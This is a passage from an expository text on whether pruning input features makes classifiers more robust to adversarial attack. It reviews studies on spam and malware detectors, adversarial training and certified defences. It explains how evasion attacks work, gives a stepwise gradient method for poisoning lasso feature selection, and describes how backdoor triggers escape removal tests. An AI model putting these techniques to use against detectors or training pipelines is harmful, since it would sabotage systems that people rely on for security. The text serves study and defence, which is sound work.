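Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) make the strongest theoretical claim for pruning in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*. They compare a classifier with an *oracle*, the person or procedure that determines the correct label. An attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer while the input stays almost the same to the oracle and keeps the same oracle label. They prove that such attacks exist if a classifier uses all the oracle's features plus a single unnecessary one, however accurate the classifier is. The attacker can change the unnecessary feature as much as needed because the oracle doesn't use it.

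A classifier that uses only features the oracle uses is robust in this sense, but it can be accurate only if it uses all of them. At the extreme, a classifier that gives every case the same answer is robust but inaccurate.

The theorem doesn't limit how far the attacker can change the unnecessary feature, but in practice there usually is a limit. If a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is 0.01, changing that pixel can move the score by at most 0.01. An unnecessary feature can still be relevant. A doctor who diagnoses heart disease from a scan doesn't need to see the tar stains on the patient's fingers, but the stains carry information about the disease. Removing every feature that the oracle doesn't use can therefore reduce accuracy if the classifier can't measure everything the oracle sees.

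Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, tested pruning on small networks that classify 28 by 28 pixel images. Their method starts with a network trained on all 784 pixels. For each of the ten classes, an optimization program searches for the image that makes the network most confident of that class while using only a few nonzero pixels. The researchers pool the chosen pixels and train a new network on them alone. Forcing the program to spread the pixels over the four quarters of the image made the new network more accurate.

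A small network classified 86.6% of handwritten digits correctly using 50 pixels chosen by the method, compared with 95.7% for the same design using all 784. Choosing the 50 pixels with the largest first-layer weights gave 80.7%, and choosing at random gave 77.4%. On pictures of clothing, the method reached 77.9%, barely better than random pixels at 77.2%, while the full network reached 86.3%.

To measure robustness, the researchers calculated the smallest L∞ change to each of 100 test images that would make the network prefer a randomly chosen wrong label. Pixel brightness ranged from 0 to 1. On digits, the average change needed rose from 0.101 with all the pixels to 0.161 with 50, and on clothing from 0.089 to 0.121.

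These gains came with a loss of eight or nine points of accuracy. They also apply only to L∞, the measure by which pruning irrelevant inputs helps most. An attacker who can black out a few pixels might find the smaller network easier to fool. The researchers also didn't measure the robustness of networks with randomly chosen pixels, so the gain may come from having fewer pixels, regardless of which ones are kept.

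### Choosing inputs with the attacker in mind

Earlier work on spam filters had found that pruning could let spammers evade detection by changing fewer words. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, responded by making the cost of evasion part of the selection. To choose m of the d available features, they maximize

G(θ) + λS(θ), subject to Σₖ θₖ = m,

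where θₖ is 1 if feature k is in the set and 0 otherwise. G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack. S is the average size of the smallest change that gets a malicious case past the classifier. The number λ sets how much security counts.

The procedure is forward selection or backward elimination, except that it also simulates attacks on each candidate classifier to estimate S. At each step, it divides every S by the largest S among the candidates, so that λ has the same meaning throughout, and then adds or removes the feature that gives the highest combined score. It stops when the set has m features.

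Suppose λ is 0.5 and there are two candidates. One is 98% accurate, and an attacker must change two words on average to evade it. The other is 97% accurate and takes six. Their scores are 0.98 + 0.5 × 2/6 = 1.15 and 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47, so the procedure chooses the second, while an ordinary wrapper would choose the first.

No formula gives the smallest successful change for nonlinear classifiers, so the program searches for it. It runs the search twice, once from the malicious case and once from the nearest legitimate one. Each search moves step by step toward a case that evades detection but stays close to the original malicious one, and the program keeps the better result.

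In the spam experiment, the filter was a linear support vector machine that classified messages by which of 500 words they contained. Zhang and colleagues selected between 1 and 499 of those words and let a simulated spammer change up to 20 words per message. They measured how much spam the filter caught when it was set to block 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, ordinary and adversarial selection did about equally well. Under attack, adversarial selection always did significantly better, even when the spammer didn't know the filter's weights and had to practice on a substitute trained on 500 other messages. But changing 20 words could still evade the filter almost every time.

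The second experiment used a nonlinear classifier on PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, but removing one may break the file, so in this experiment attackers could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. Adversarial selection again did better on average, but when the attacker knew the classifier perfectly, few of the differences were statistically significant.

The method had mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. This makes sense if attackers can only add keywords, because they could then imitate a legitimate file by adding what such files contain, but couldn't remove the signs of malware.

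Both experiments compare two ways of choosing the same number of features, so they show that the choice matters but don't directly test whether to prune at all. The method also takes a lot of computation because it simulates attacks for every candidate at every step. A score based on how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights needs less computation, but it didn't work as a substitute. Across 200 classifiers, the score had almost no correlation with how hard the classifiers actually were to evade.

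### Number of changes or share of inputs?

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute the claim that pruning makes classifiers less secure. They begin with an example of how an irrelevant feature gets a weight. Two classes differ in one feature, a second feature is random, and each class has only ten training cases. A support vector machine trained on both features fits the noise in the second, which tilts its boundary away from the best one. An attacker can exploit the gap between the two boundaries. When the machine is trained on only the relevant feature, its boundary is close to the best one.

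They then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten sevens from nines, using lasso penalties of different strengths. When a classifier used ten pixels instead of 784, the total change an attacker needed fell to about a third, but the largest change to any single pixel rose about tenfold. The straight-line distance stayed about the same except in the smallest model, where it fell. This is roughly what one would expect if the penalty removes both irrelevant and redundant pixels.

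Bao and colleagues argue that total distances aren't comparable between models with different numbers of inputs. They divide each distance by its largest possible value, which for inputs between 0 and 1 is f for L1, √f for L2 and 1 for L∞, where f is the number of inputs. After this adjustment, pruning improved security by all three measures. Accuracy fell by about 4.5% for sevens and nines with ten pixels, 6% for ransomware with ten of 232 features, and 0.3% for PDF malware with ten of 114.

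The two examples from the start of the section show what the adjustment does. The classifier with 100 copies and the one with a single copy count as equally secure, because an attacker has to flip more than half of the inputs in both. But a spammer who had to change 51 words before pruning has to change only one afterwards. In the other example, pruning the 100 irrelevant inputs makes the adjusted L1 distance 101 times as large, even though the attacker makes the same change to the relevant input before and after.

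The share of altered inputs could matter if someone is screening for suspicious cases. Bao and colleagues found that the statistical difference between altered and ordinary images grew as they removed pixels, and concluded that attacks become easier to detect. However, the difference between two sets of ordinary images grew at about the same rate, so altered images didn't stand out more relative to normal variation. Some of the growth probably comes from the formula, which scores the similarity of two images x and z as

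xᵀz / (‖x‖₁‖z‖₁).

For two uniformly gray images with f pixels, this equals 1/f, so it rises as f falls, whether or not anyone has altered the images.

### Informative but fragile

An input can be highly relevant and still easy to attack. Suppose feature A is 0.1 in every positive case and −0.1 in every negative one, while feature B is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. B adds nothing once A is known, so a selection algorithm would keep A and drop B. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can always reverse the sign of A and never that of B. Under attack, a classifier that uses A is always wrong, while one that uses B is still right 90% of the time.

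Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that features like A explain much of the vulnerability of image classifiers. According to Elimadi's summary of their account in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), the classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but don't survive small changes. The usual defense is *adversarial training*, in which the network also trains on inputs altered to increase its error. This pushes the network to ignore fragile patterns, even though they are informative.

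Elimadi's August 2026 study tested this in a tiny network with known fragile features. The network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct the originals. Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that a small change could easily overwhelm the weaker ones. Most features were zero in each case. At all four levels of sparsity, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

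The result fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, but the test made the outcome likely. The allowed change was 10% of the average length of an input, or roughly 1, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2. Dropping the weak features also added little error, because losing one adds 900 times less squared error than losing a strong one. The network reconstructs its inputs rather than predicting labels, and a real classifier may lose much more accuracy by dropping its fragile features.

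Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, looked for stable features inside an image classifier. They compared the network's last hidden layer on an image and on an altered copy, and switched off the 50 units that changed most. When they did this during both training and testing, accuracy on altered images was 81.6%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.2%, compared with 84.7%.

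No real system could do this, because it would need the original image to know which units had changed. The choice of units may also reveal something about the original image. A version that had only the altered image was 63.4% accurate under attack. The main tests used one standard type of attack, so the defense might still fail against an attack designed specifically for it. Bao and colleagues point out that many defenses have failed this way.

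### Recent work on malware

Malware detection is the main practical use of these ideas, because attackers there have a strong reason to look for weak features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares several defenses. One uses example attacks to find features that are not fragile and discards the rest. It kept less than 2% of the features and produced the most robust detectors of any single defense, but they were somewhat worse at recognizing malware. Adversarial training stopped about 95% of attacks without this loss. The paper's own method, ERDALT, was about as robust as adversarial training and kept at least 84.9% of the features. Combining the two stopped every attack, but detection again got somewhat worse.

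Other recent detectors use many subsets of the features instead of one. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) scores each feature on how much it influences a classifier and how stable it is under attack. It then trains a group of classifiers, half on the features with the best combined scores, a quarter on the most influential features, and a quarter on the most stable ones.

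*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) drops features at random during training. It divides 2,381 features into groups of about 50 correlated features and keeps only a random selection of groups each time. It also adds random noise to 10% of the features that remain. Dropping whole groups matters because a classifier could otherwise reconstruct a missing feature from its near-copies.

Random subsets of features can also guarantee protection against a limited attacker. Suppose there are 48 groups of features, and a detector takes a vote among classifiers that each see ten random groups. An attacker who controls one group can affect only the classifiers that see it, about 21% of them (10/48). If "malware" leads by more than 42 percentage points, this attacker can't overturn the vote, but one who controls many groups can.

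The broadest recent comparison of ordinary selection methods, *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, November 2026), found mixed results. It tested four ways of reducing the inputs with five types of classifier, on a security dataset with 16 classes and more than 260 features. The attacks included false training labels, a hidden trigger, and a single number added to every input when the classifier was used. All four methods reduced the loss of accuracy in every attack for support vector machines, but none did so consistently for random forests. Recursive feature elimination made decision trees more vulnerable to the added number. Ranking features by shuffling or by mutual information generally gave the most consistent improvements.

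Their measure of improvement is

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack, before reduction) − (the same difference after reduction).

This score can be positive even if accuracy under attack falls. If reduction lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 70% and accuracy under attack from 60% to 55%, the score is 30 − 15 = 15 points, although the classifier is worse in both situations. The attack that adds one number to every input is also fairly weak, because it can't choose the harmful direction for each input separately.

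### Poisoning the selection

An attacker can make a meaningless feature look relevant by adding false training records in which the feature matches the label. For example, many spam filters learn from messages that users have labeled, so a spammer with an account can contribute labels. Security companies also collect malware by leaving vulnerable machines exposed on the internet, where attackers can plant their own files.

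Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, developed a more effective attack on the lasso and two related methods. It adjusts one false example at a time:

1. Train the target method on the real data together with the false examples.
2. Calculate how a small change to one false example would affect the trained model's loss on the real data.
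3. Change that example in the direction that increases the loss, within the allowed range.
4. Move to the next false example and repeat until the loss stops rising.

The attack was tested on PDF malware detection, with 300 unpoisoned training files and 114 keywords as input features. Without poisoning, the lasso misclassified about 2% of test files. When false examples made up 20% of the training data, it misclassified about 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Adding copies of random training files with the wrong labels did far less damage than the calculated attack.

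The effect on the chosen features appeared much sooner. To measure it, Xiao and colleagues compared the k highest-weighted features before and after poisoning, using

(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)),

where d is the total number of features and r is the number on both lists. The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for lists chosen at random. For two random lists of 30 keywords out of 114, one would expect about eight in common. With less than 5% of the training data poisoned, or fewer than 16 false files, the lasso's index was already close to zero.

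The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the actual training set. Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can almost completely control the selection, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that an attacker can make the selection nearly unrelated to the original one. The attacker didn't try to force the lasso to choose a particular set of features.

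Ridge regression kept its ranking of features better than the other two methods. The researchers suggest this is because it spreads weight over more features, which limits the effect of each training example. Spreading weight evenly also helped against evasion attacks that change a few inputs. An unstable selection can therefore be a security problem as well as a nuisance for scientists. Leaving out some of the data sources and checking whether the chosen features change could reveal tampering.

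### Dependence that the data can't reveal

Some inputs never change in the training data. In the handwritten digits that Zhao and colleagues used, many pixels near the border are black in all or nearly all training images. When a network trains by gradient descent, the update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its input. If a pixel is always black and black has the value 0, its weights stay at their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them.

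An attacker can activate these weights even though normal images don't. Suppose a linear classifier has 100 border pixels that are 0 in every training image, half with a leftover weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. Changing the 50 pixels with the harmful sign from 0 to 1 moves the score by 5. Shuffling a border pixel's values among the training images would show no effect, since they are all the same, and deleting the pixel and retraining wouldn't affect accuracy. Only a test with values from outside the data could reveal the dependence.

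Pruning is a good solution for inputs that never vary in the training data. Such an input can't help distinguish the training cases, so removing it doesn't hurt performance on similar data and stops attackers from exploiting it. If the input's constant value isn't zero, one should add its contribution to the model's constant term, as the earlier perceptron example shows.

Combinations of inputs can have the same problem, even if each input varies. Suppose columns A and B are always equal and a model computes

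50A − 49B.

On all the available data, this gives the same score as reading A alone. When both columns are 1, the score is 1. An attacker can bring it to zero by lowering A and raising B by about 0.01 each, but would have to change A by 1 if the model read only A. No test that keeps A and B equal can distinguish the two models, as with the two identical columns described earlier.

Gradient descent doesn't correct this, because A and B always have the same value, so their weights receive the same updates and the difference between them never changes. A ridge penalty shrinks the difference, and dropping B and retraining removes it. One can also replace the inputs with their principal components and drop the components that hardly vary. According to Bao and colleagues, an earlier study by Bhagoji and colleagues found that this makes classifiers more robust. But a direction with little variation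 may still be informative, like the fragile feature with values of 0.1 and −0.1, so removing it can lower accuracy.

An attacker can also create hidden dependence on purpose. In a *backdoor attack*, a form of poisoning, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model behaves normally on it and removal tests there can't reveal the backdoor. Tests on random inputs are unlikely to reveal it either. If the trigger is a particular combination of 20 yes/no inputs, a random combination matches it about once in a million tries.

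Dropping inputs prevents such an attack only if the trigger doesn't work without them. In Meymani and Razavi-Far's test, the trigger was a small number added to every second feature, so any fairly large selection of features would probably keep part of it. For decision trees, dropping inputs made little difference to this attack.

Other defenses remove or weaken hidden units that clean data rarely activate, much like the soft pruning described earlier, assuming that some of those units respond to the trigger. This can fail if the trigger acts through units that the network also needs for normal inputs, and an attacker who expects pruning can try to train the network that way. As with soft pruning, this defense can also remove something useful that the clean data happen to lack, and nobody can check the result without an example of the trigger.
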